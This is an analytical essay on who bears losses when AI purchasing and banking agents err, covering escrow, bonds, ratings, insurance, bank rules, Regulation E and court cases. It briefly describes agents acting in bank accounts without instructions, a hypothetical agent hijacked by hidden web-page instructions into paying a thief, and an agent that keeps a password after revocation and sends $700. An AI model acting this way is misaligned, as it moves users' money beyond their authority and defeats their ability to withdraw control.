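In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. For the pumps, it could work like this:

1. **Lock.** The firm's agent pays $38,000 to the escrow holder, and the seller confirms that the money is there.
2. **Deliver.** The seller ships the pumps.
3. **Release or return.** The firm inspects the pumps. The holder then pays the seller, or returns the money if the pumps do not match the order.
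4. **Time out.** If nobody acts by the deadline, the money goes to whichever side the agreement names.

The last step matters because either side could exploit it. If the money goes back to the firm by default, the firm can get free pumps by stalling, and if it goes to the seller, the seller can ship late and wait to be paid.

Card payments have long had a similar step, in which the bank first reserves the buyer's money and later pays it out. Shopify's *Commerce Payments Protocol* notes that blockchain payments lacked this step. Most agent payments through x402, a protocol developed by Coinbase, still lack it. When an agent requests a paid resource, the server replies with web error code 402, "Payment Required". x402's *Payment Schemes* shows that the reply lists the price, the currency, the blockchain network and the address to pay. The agent repeats its request with a signed payment, usually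 in USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain, and the server delivers the resource.

Coinbase says these payments settle in about a second and are then irreversible, which protects sellers but means buyers must choose carefully whom they pay. Buyers get a refund only if the seller decides to send a new payment. Coinbase's software can limit buyers' losses by capping each payment and the total over a period, and by restricting whom the agent may pay. It sets the money aside before each payment goes out, so payments in progress count towards the total.

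*Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026) proposed an escrow option for the x402 protocol, and the protocol's maintainers accepted it in May. The payment names a party who can release the money to the seller or return it to the buyer. If that party does nothing by the deadline, the buyer can take the money back.

### How large a bond has to be

A bond protects buyers with the seller's own money. The seller deposits it with an independent holder under an agreement that defines misconduct and names a judge. Buyers have a set period to file a claim with evidence. If the judge upholds the claim, the seller forfeits the bond. Otherwise, the seller gets it back when the period ends.

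If a seller gains G by cheating and is caught with probability p, a bond of B costs the cheat pB on average. Cheating stops paying when pB is at least G, so the condition is

B ≥ G / p

If the seller can save $10 a pump by fitting inferior motors, it gains $2,000 on 200 pumps. With a 40% chance of getting caught, the bond has to be at least $5,000. If a seller who gets caught also has to hand back the $2,000, a bond of $3,000 is enough.

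The formula covers one sale at a time. A seller that cheats ten buyers on the same day gains $20,000 and still loses only $5,000, so somebody has to set aside part of the bond for each open order. A program on a blockchain can do this, because every buyer can see how much of the bond is already committed.

Bonds also cost honest sellers money. At 10% interest, locking up $5,000 for 30 days costs about $41, which is minor for a pump order but far too much for a data request priced at a tenth of a cent. If the judge wrongly forfeits one bond in 100, honest sellers lose another $50 per order on average. And if the forfeited money goes to the buyer, the buyer has a reason to complain about good pumps.

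A bond large enough to deter cheating may still be far too small to compensate the victim. The firm would receive $5,000 for pumps that cost it $38,000. The formula is of little use for honest mistakes, since a seller who ships the wrong crate gains nothing from the error.

### Who decides that someone cheated

Escrow and bonds both depend on whoever judges disputes. When A1igator proposed the escrow option, a reviewer asked how anyone would decide that a refund was due, and called a customer's unhappiness with a service "inherently subjective". A1igator replied that the underlying software leaves such questions to whoever implements it. The reviewer suggested letting the facilitator decide, but A1igator objected that this would require too much trust in the facilitator. The maintainers therefore settled who can move the money, but not when it should be moved.

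A judge can be bribed. A seller about to lose $38,000 would profit from paying any smaller bribe, and a judge who earns $100 a case under a pseudonym has little reason to refuse. A panel of anonymous jurors makes bribery more expensive, but with five jurors the seller needs only three votes and may already secretly control some of them.

An honest judge can also get the facts wrong. Software can confirm that a payment went through, but a blockchain has no record of what is in a crate, so in a dispute over pumps someone has to go to the warehouse and read the label. Disputes are easier to settle when the product is a computation, because a challenger can run it again. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, one project describes such a procedure, which allows 24 hours for challenges before a result becomes final.

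### Why newcomers have to pay

A good reputation can deter cheating as a bond does, without locking up cash. If a seller's ratings will bring in $5,000 of extra profit, and cheating would destroy those ratings, the seller has as much to lose as if it had deposited $5,000. Reputation doesn't deter a seller that has no ratings or plans to close anyway.

It also disappears if the seller can start again under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by the economist Eric Friedman and the computer scientist Paul Resnick, analyses a game in which strangers meet repeatedly and can cooperate or cheat. If new names are free and newcomers are treated the same as established players, a cheat can return as a newcomer. Cooperation therefore requires newcomers to accept worse treatment until they have built a record, and the paper shows that no other arrangement does substantially better.

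If a pump seller could gain $2,000 by cheating, starting again under a new identity has to cost it at least $2,000 to deter it. For example, a new seller might have to earn $200 less on each of its first ten orders. This is like a bond paid in instalments, except that honest newcomers never get the money back.

Friedman and Resnick considered two remedies, an entry fee and a trusted body that issues each person only one name. Neither works easily for agents. A fee high enough to stop a fraudster may also keep out a small supplier, and issuing one name per person requires someone to verify people, which open networks avoid. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register identities and copy models at negligible cost. They propose attaching collateral to an agent's actions beforehand, because a vote on its reputation comes too late if one bad decision has already emptied a fund.

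### ERC-8004's three registries

The most ambitious attempt at a public reputation system for agents is ERC-8004, a standard for registries on blockchains that went live in January 2026. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* sets out an early version:

- The **identity registry** gives each agent a number and a link to a file that lists its services, such as its A2A and MCP addresses.
- The **reputation registry** stores customers' scores, with optional labels and a link to evidence such as proof of payment.
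- The **validation registry** stores verdicts from independent checkers, who might rerun the agent's work. Paying or penalising the checkers is left to others.

The owner can transfer an agent's identity, so a fraudster could buy one with good ratings. According to the text, fake reviewers can also still inflate scores. In that version, customers needed an agent's authorisation to rate it, and scores ran from 0 to 100. In the registries in use, however, anyone except the agent's owner or operator can rate it without having bought anything, and the score can be almost any number.

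Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
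| Typical cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from the same source. A shared source suggests fake reviewers, but an ordinary company that funds its customers' wallets would create the same pattern, so the share of fakes could be lower than the share flagged. The lack of evidence behind the ratings is harder to explain innocently. At least 98.7% of ratings on each network came with no proof of a payment or a task, and only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 uses there.

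Faking a score is also extremely cheap. To raise the average of n ratings from m to a target τ, when the top rating is 100, a seller needs about

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

extra top ratings. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more to reach 90, at a total cost of under three cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that a single fake one is enough. Without a maximum score, even a long record is no protection. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero.

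Taking the median would stop that last attack. Xiong and colleagues also recommend tying each rating to a verified payment and making influence cost more when more money is at stake. They found no working validation registry on the three networks. Registrations have kept rising regardless. A later revision of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 530,266 on 16 networks by September 1, 2026, and found signs that people were registering in bulk, hoping for free tokens.

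### Agents that pay themselves

Requiring proof of payment would help only if payments were hard to fake. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over the 280 days to June 23. They totaled $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. In 21% of the payments, the payer and recipient were the same wallet, or the money circulated within a closed group. Another 64% were between linked wallets, which could be fraud or a company's internal bookkeeping.

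Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name. At most $20.3 million, or 46% of the total, could have been genuine. Facilitators normally cover the blockchain's fees, so anyone can create payments almost for free. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583.

A dishonest seller could pay itself a few cents and attach the proof of payment to a glowing review. Weighting reviews by the amount paid doesn't solve this if the money returns to the seller. A buyer would need to know that the reviewer and seller were different people, which would require verified identity.

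Coinbase's directory of x402 services has a similar weakness, because a service needs only one successful payment to be listed. Coinbase advises treating the directory as "a catalog, not an endorsement". Most of the 25,163 listings on Base that Ling and colleagues examined were duplicates. Together, the listings led to only 811 distinct recipients, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10.

### What an insurer needs to know

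An insurer collects small premiums from many customers and pays the few who have losses. To set a premium, it needs a history of similar losses. If 1,000 firms used purchasing agents for a year and ten of them each bought $38,000 of useless goods, the estimated risk would be 1%. With so few losses, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%, so the fair premium would be between $180 and $700, before the insurer's expenses. By the time the insurer had collected this history, the provider would probably have replaced the agents' model.

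The insurer also needs most losses to happen independently. With 1,000 independent customers, each with a 1% chance of a loss per year, it expects ten losses a year, and a reserve of $760,000, enough for 20 losses, is sufficient in more than 99 years out of 100. If all 1,000 customers use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that an update makes every copy ignore voltage, the average loss is still $380,000 a year, but all 1,000 losses happen at once and total $38 million. The insurer then needs 50 times the reserve, and signing up more customers of the same AI provider only increases the potential loss. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 simultaneous losses caused by one AI provider's mistake.

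Finally, the insurer needs to know who its customer is so that it can inspect them, raise their premium after a loss, or refuse to renew their policy. It can do this with the pump firm but not with an anonymous seller. Insurance is therefore easiest to get for those whom counterparties can already trace.

### Exclusions and new policies

Many insurers have limited their coverage of AI. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, stops a general liability policy from covering injury and damage arising from generative AI, while CG 40 48 excludes only claims such as defamation and some advertising claims. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, drafted for policies that cover directors and professional errors, applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG and Great American also sought regulators'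 permission for exclusions, although AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use them.

Some companies sell insurance against AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, whose policies are backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a system before insuring it and pays if its performance later drops. In Armilla's example, a policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, has offered up to $50 million of cover for losses caused by agents.

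A policy that pays for deterioration does not cover faults an agent had from the start, so the pump firm could not claim if its agent had overlooked missing voltages from the first day. Policies also usually make the customer bear the first part of any loss, partly to keep the customer careful. With an excess of $25,000, the firm could recover at most $13,000 of its $38,000 loss.

### What the pump firm could recover

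| Loss | Deposit | Reputation | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller ships pumps other than those it quoted | Escrow returns the money if the judge gets the facts right | Warns later buyers, unless the seller changes its name | Pays if the policy covers suppliers' fraud |
| The seller ships the 120-volt pumps it quoted | Escrow pays the seller | The seller has earned a good rating | Pays only if the policy covers the agent's own errors |
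| The firm's agents crash a small supplier's shop | None, unless the shop required one | The shop may not know whom to rate | The firm's liability policy may exclude AI, or cover only injury and physical damage |

The second row describes the original purchase, where most of escrow's protection is useless because the seller kept its word. A bond from the sub-agent's operator would be more useful. The operator could agree to forfeit it whenever a report omits a requirement from the instruction, which software can check by comparing the two. But the bond would have to be close to $38,000 to fully compensate the firm, and few operators would risk that much for the fee on a price search.

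The shop could protect itself with small charges. If it gave each visitor 100 free requests and charged a tenth of a cent for each one after, an agent with a $20 daily limit would have to stop after about 20,000 paid requests, which takes four minutes at 5,000 requests a minute. But if every new sub-agent counts as a new visitor, each gets its own 100 free requests. The shop's insurance might cover lost sales, though such policies often start paying only after several hours offline, and the shop lost its $12,000 in a single day.

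The gap between losses and compensation would be largest if a widely used model had a fault. If the provider's agent bought the wrong pumps for 1,000 firms in the same week, the firms would lose $38 million in total. A provider with $5 million of insurance and no other assets could pay each firm about $5,000.

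## Outside agents in bank accounts and online shops

A firm that cannot collect from a bankrupt provider may turn to the bank or card company that moved its money, because that company is solvent, regulated and easy to find. But in the autumn of 2026, several large US banks tried to keep customers' agents out of their systems, and some told customers that the customers would be responsible for whatever an agent did there.

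In these disputes, an agent from the open web enters a closed, regulated system with the customer's permission but not the operator's. A stock exchange avoids the problem because every order has to come through a member. A bank's website lets in anyone who has the customer's password and passes the login checks, so the bank may not be able to tell whether the customer or her software is using the account.

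### From blocked agents to new terms

Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) on October 22 that major US banks were finding outside agents operating in customers' accounts. Most of these agents had the customer's permission and password, although most banks require customers to log in themselves. Some agents also contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions. One executive said their bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had broken in. These accounts come from unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no "rogue AI agents" on its platforms.

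By then the banks had begun to restrict access. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, describes three policies. Bank of America is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan is blocking outside agents until it has built tools to protect customers. Citi does not let them log in or make transactions, but customers can give some outside services read-only access. Mills reports that most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it. A read-only agent can warn a customer that her rent will overdraw her account, but it can't move money to cover it.

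Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises changes that took effect on November 24. If a customer uses an outside AI tool, requests sent through it "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The customer is responsible for managing the tool's access, and the bank may block it. A customer who lets another person use her account is also responsible for what that person does through Wells Fargo's own AI tools.

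Citi now cautions customers against using outside agents and tells them they are responsible for what those agents do, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). Inteligencia's blog post *AI Agent Liability* (2026) lists PNC and Citizens as having similar terms.

Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions in October, though officials thought the law might need clarifying. They seem less comfortable with the banks' liability terms. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were examining these policies. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) described an inquiry into whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. Regulators can consistently welcome the blocks and question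 the terms, because the blocks prevent losses and the terms determine who pays when a block fails.

### Security or cheap deposits?

Banks have a strong security case for blocking outside agents. A hijacked agent with a customer's password can empty her account before anyone notices. JPMorgan warned of rogue agents that could number in the thousands. Until agents can identify themselves, a bank that wants to stop the dangerous ones has little choice but to block every agent it can detect.

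But banks would also lose a lot of money if harmless agents got in. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, who warned that AI assistants could automatically move idle cash into accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, so a balance of $10,000 earns $10 a year instead of at least $330. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half the three banks' combined earnings.

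Critics had evidence of this motive because US lenders themselves had told regulators that agents could move idle deposits elsewhere. The banks can reply that they use cheap deposits to fund loans, so a sudden outflow would also affect borrowers. That is a reasonable concern about the financial system, but it is unrelated to whether an agent is safe, and a customer whose bank blocks her agent can't tell whether the bank was worried about safety or deposits.

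### What makes a transfer unauthorised

Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, applies alongside the banks' terms and limits how much a customer can lose through an unauthorised transfer. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit from it.

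The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the customer gave the "access device", unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, says an access device can be a card, a code or any other means of access that the customer can use to start a transfer. A banking password would normally count as one.

If a card or password is lost or stolen, the limit depends on how quickly the customer reports it, as eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets out:

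| When the customer tells the bank | The most she can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for the earlier transfers, plus any later ones that a report within the 60 days would have prevented |

In an example from CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, a thief steals a card on Monday, and the customer notices the same day but reports it only on Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the customer owes $500: $50 for Tuesday and $450 for Thursday. If the thief takes the $600 on Tuesday and the $100 on Thursday, she owes only $150, because her delay cost the bank only $100. Many customers owe nothing, since card networks typically promise zero liability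 for unauthorised debit card payments, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* notes.

Regulators wrote these rules with thieves and relatives in mind, so applying them to software takes some guesswork. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law.

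### Three transfers that go wrong

Suppose a customer gives her agent her banking password and tells it to pay a plumber $400. The agent misreads the invoice and sends $4,000. Regulation E probably does not help her. If the agent is only a tool, she initiated the transfer herself. If a court treats the agent's provider as the person who initiated it, the exception for people to whom a customer has given access applies, because she gave the provider her password. Under the official commentary, a customer who lends her card to a relative is likewise fully liable if the relative withdraws more than she allowed. She can still ask the plumber to return the extra $3,600, which the law generally requires him to do.

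Suppose a customer's agent follows instructions hidden in a web page and sends $2,000 to a thief. The bank could argue that the transfer came from software the customer had let into her account. She could reply that she gave access to the agent, not to the thief, who used it to take her money without authority.

No court appears to have decided whether a transfer made by a customer's hijacked agent is unauthorised under Regulation E. If a thief takes control of her computer and makes a transfer, it is unauthorised. If he deceives her into sending the money herself, Regulation E generally does not protect her. Hijacking an agent resembles the second case because the thief uses deception, but it resembles the first because the customer does not decide to send the money. The first comparison seems better, because Regulation E's protection depends on who initiated the transfer, and the thief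 was the only person who wanted this one.

If the customer wins that argument, the bank cannot make her bear more of the loss for being careless. Under the CFPB comments, even a customer who writes her PIN on her card keeps the normal limits on her liability, and the same should apply to a customer who lets an agent read untrustworthy websites.

In the last case, the customer disconnects the agent on Monday, but it has kept a copy of her password and sends $700 on Tuesday. Her liability depends on whom she told. If she only changed a setting in the agent's app, the exception may still apply and she could lose the whole $700. If she also told the bank on Monday that the agent could no longer make transfers, Tuesday's transfer is unauthorised and she should owe nothing. It is therefore safer for anyone who stops using an agent to tell the bank as well as change the password.

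A bank's own monitoring could also matter, because notice can count as given once the bank knows of circumstances that reasonably suggest an unauthorised transfer. A bank that detects an unfamiliar agent in an account at 2 a.m. and does nothing until noon may have trouble holding the customer liable for a transfer made at 11 a.m.

### Whether the new terms can add to a customer's losses

Under the CFPB comments, no agreement with a bank can make a customer liable for more of an unauthorised transfer than Regulation E allows. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) describes customers as "fully liable" for incorrect transfers by AI assistants. That is probably right for the plumber's $4,000 but not for a transfer made after the customer has told the bank to stop.

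The banks could argue that their terms do not raise the limits, because the terms only establish that a request from the customer's agent is authorised. Accepting this argument could defeat the purpose of the rule, because a bank could then turn a theft into an authorised payment by defining every request from an agent as the customer's own. Regulation E refers to "actual authority", which depends on what the customer allowed, so a court should look at that first.

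The terms may therefore change little in law, but a customer who reads that she is responsible for her agent may never ask for her money back. The terms also weaken the bank's incentive to improve its monitoring, even though the bank can notice a hijacked agent much more easily than its customers can.

Regulation E does not protect the pump firm, because it covers only accounts for personal, family or household use. Under the state laws that govern most business transfers, a bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure can often treat a payment order as the firm's own, even if nobody at the firm authorised it. The firm could ask its bank for a separate login with a low payment limit before giving an agent access to the account.

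### Licensed access in the EU and UK

European customers are somewhat less protected when they are careless. A customer normally loses at most €50 in the EU, or £35 in the UK, when someone misuses a stolen card or password, but a customer who was grossly negligent can bear the whole loss. A bank might argue that giving a password to an unlicensed agent was grossly negligent.

European rules are more generous about access. Banks in the EU and UK must let licensed payment companies start payments with the customer's consent, and may refuse only for objective reasons linked to unauthorised or fraudulent access. An agent's provider that obtained such a licence, or worked through a company that had one, would not need the customer's password. For an online payment, the customer must usually give an approval tied to the amount and recipient, which would give her a chance to notice that $400 had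 become $4,000.

The UK also requires banks to reimburse up to £85,000 to most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic bank transfer. It is unclear how this rule applies when the fraudster tricks the customer's agent without the customer's knowledge.

### How card networks recognise an agent

Card companies have chosen to admit and identify agents. Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a directory of public keys. The signature covers the site's address and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse it later at another shop. It also indicates whether the agent is browsing or paying. The shop can then let the agent in and still block unknown bots.

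Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents before they can pay. It replaces the customer's card number with a token, which is a substitute number tied to the agent and the customer's consent. The cardholder's bank can see that an agent made the payment, and cancelling the token stops the agent without cancelling the card. This is safer than typing a card number into a chat.

These schemes solve the bank executive's problem of not knowing which agent has arrived, though a registered agent can still buy 120-volt pumps.

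OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, lets agents pay merchants, but the user has to approve every purchase, as Wagman explains in *Your AI agent has a wallet* (2026). Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, expects that requirement to disappear because an agent that needs approval for each payment is only "a faster checkout button". Approval also affects liability, because a user who taps "approve" on a flight for the wrong weekend has authorised it and will find it harder to complain than someone whose agent booked it alone.

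### Authorised, delivered and wrong

OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to merchants and keep the usual card dispute rights. Cardholders can generally dispute a payment they did not authorise, or goods that never arrived or did not match their description. In an example from Wagman, a user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's agent that leaves out checked bags. None of these grounds for dispute applies, because the user authorised the spending and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

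The pump order has the same problem. If the firm had paid by card and disputed the payment, the seller would only have had to produce its quote for 120-volt, non-returnable pumps. A card dispute can't recover money from the provider or the sub-agent's operator, because it can only reverse a payment between the cardholder and the merchant.

Signed mandates, such as those in Google's AP2, would provide better evidence of what the user asked for. Wagman wants them to also record trade-offs, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". She also wants rules set in advance for who bears the loss, perhaps the party that could have prevented it most cheaply.

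### What happened with chip cards

Card networks have moved losses in this way before. Criminals used to copy a card's magnetic stripe and use the copy in shops, and the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. Chips are much harder to copy, but they work only if the bank puts one in the card and the shop has a terminal that reads it. Neither side wanted to pay for the upgrade while the other delayed.

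In October 2015 the main US card networks began assigning counterfeit losses to whichever side had not adopted chips. The shop's side paid if a criminal used a copy of a chip card at a shop that could read only stripes, and the bank paid if the shop had a chip terminal but the bank had issued a card without a chip. If both had upgraded, the loss generally stayed with the bank. The networks delayed the deadline for petrol pumps until 2021. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with chip terminals fell by about three-quarters in a little over three years, but criminals moved to online shopping, where a chip does not help.

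A similar rule for agents could use signed mandates in place of chips. For the pumps, it might look like this:

| What happened | Who would bear the loss |
|---|---|
| The firm's agent could not send a signed mandate | The agent's provider |
| The mandate required 230 volts, but the seller's software could not read mandates | The seller |
| Both sides supported mandates, but the payment company never compared the mandate with the order | The payment company |
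| The agent wrote "pumps" in the mandate and left out the voltage | Nobody clearly, since every party used the technology |

The comparison is weakest in the last row, because deciding whether a mandate captures what someone wanted takes judgement, unlike checking whether a terminal reads chips. A rule like this would still encourage everyone to adopt mandates, and it would settle the cases in which a simple check would have caught the error.

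Wagman doubts that companies will agree on such a rule themselves, because each would prefer that another company bear the loss. The chip rule is a partial counterexample, since private card networks imposed it without a new law. But the networks could do so because every bank and shop that took their cards had already agreed to follow their rules. AI providers would have to join on similar terms, which they might accept if it were the only way for their agents to pay by card.

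### Amazon v. Perplexity

Card rules do not cover whether an online shop may block a customer's agent altogether. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. It sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and a similar California law.

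On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company that combined people's social media accounts was held liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. In her view, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if it had the user's. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

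At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. On August 4 the court rejected that comparison and cancelled the order. It held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that this depended on how the assistant works:

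1. Comet runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser.
2. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on where to click.
4. The user's computer carries out the instructions on Amazon's site.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's. The assistant could not be the intruder either, because the law applies to persons and the judges considered the assistant a tool.

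On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, and the case continues in the lower court.

The court decided who had entered Amazon's site, so it did not have to decide whether Amazon's refusal would have made the entry unlawful for someone else. Many accounts overstate the ruling by treating it as a decision that a user's permission is enough. The court also left open contract and tort claims, and whether the result would differ for a more independent agent or one whose provider contacts the site directly. OpenAI's Operator ran its browser on OpenAI's own computers, so a similar agent might not have Perplexity's defence.

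The ruling may also leave users more exposed. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the judges worried about making ordinary users criminals. But the judges confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users instead. Suing its own customers would be strange, but Amazon could also close their accounts.

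A bank could use the court's reasoning to argue that an agent is a tool and the customer is the one who acts, so a transfer by the agent is the customer's own and falls outside the protection of Regulation E. The decision does not settle that question, because the judges limited it to the hacking laws. Even under this reasoning, a thief who hijacks the agent is a different user from the customer.

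### A right to send an agent

The court did not say when a site should have to admit an agent. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that users should be able to send an agent to do what they may already do in their own accounts, provided the agent meets a published standard. The agent would act in the user's name with no new permissions, and the user could withdraw its authority at any time.

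Zhang and Xu argue that an agent's provider has to spend money adapting its software to a site, which can then block the agent or demand a large share of the gains. A provider that expects this will not invest. They model the bargaining with Shapley values, which give each party the average value it adds across every order in which the parties could join.

In a simplified version with invented figures, a user group, a provider and a bank can together create gains worth $12 million, but the provider must first spend $5 million. If the bank can veto the agent, no gains are possible without all three, and each gets $4 million. The provider would lose $1 million, so it does not invest. Now suppose users have a right to send the agent, and they and the provider can create $9 million without the bank's cooperation. The bank's share falls to $1 million, and the users and the provider get $5.5 million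 each. The provider earns $500,000 after its costs, so it invests.

An unconditional right of access would lead agent providers to spend too little on safety, because some of the harm from an unsafe agent falls on the bank and other customers. Zhang and Xu therefore propose making this right depend on certification. A certified agent would have to stay within the user's authorisation, limit its requests, collect only the data it needs, keep logs and stop when the user revokes its access. A site could still suspend it, but would have to record its reasons and allow an appeal. Permission to compare products would not include permission to pay, and irreversible transfers would need separate confirmation.

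They would divide liability as follows:

| Party | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Agent's provider | Actions outside the user's authorisation, unsafe automation, privacy breaches, missing logs, ignored revocations |
| Bank or shop | Unfair exclusion of certified agents, refusals without recorded reasons, careless login security |
| User | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions, overriding required warnings |
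| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews, failure to update standards after known risks |

This favours customers much more than the banks' terms do. If an agent kept using a password after the customer disconnected it, the provider would pay, whether or not the customer had told the bank. The provider would probably also be responsible for a hijacked agent. Responsibility for the $4,000 payment to the plumber is less clear, because the customer authorised a payment to him and the provider could argue that the agent acted within its authority and only got the amount wrong. A $400 limit in the authorisation would settle the question. Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk agents carry insurance or post a bond.

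Zhang and Xu acknowledge that certification could go wrong in several ways. A lenient standard would give dangerous agents protected access, and a strict one would keep small providers out. A bank that certified agents itself could reject its competitors' products, while a government agency might be too slow to keep up with new attacks. Zhang and Xu lean towards independent auditors under public supervision where the site competes with the agents.

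The evidence for the proposal is also theoretical. Certified access did better than either extreme in 13 of 14 versions of the model, but the model uses numbers chosen to illustrate the argument rather than estimated from real markets. The least certain assumption is probably that a certifier can measure an agent's risk accurately enough to set a threshold.

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, would presume that an agent acting with its user's permission is authorised. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would instead require covered platforms to admit authorised outside agents (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* reports that the June draft applied to services with more than 50 million US users a month, including personal finance services, and required fair terms with fees tied to cost and risk. The largest banks'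 apps might be covered, but a small bank's would not.

Banks could begin by letting certified agents transfer money only between accounts that belong to the same customer, such as from her checking account to her savings account at another institution. A thief who took over such an agent could steal very little, provided the bank had verified both accounts and the agent could not add new ones. Banks would also lose more low-interest deposits to these transfers than to any others, so a bank that refused to allow them would find it hard to give security as the reason.
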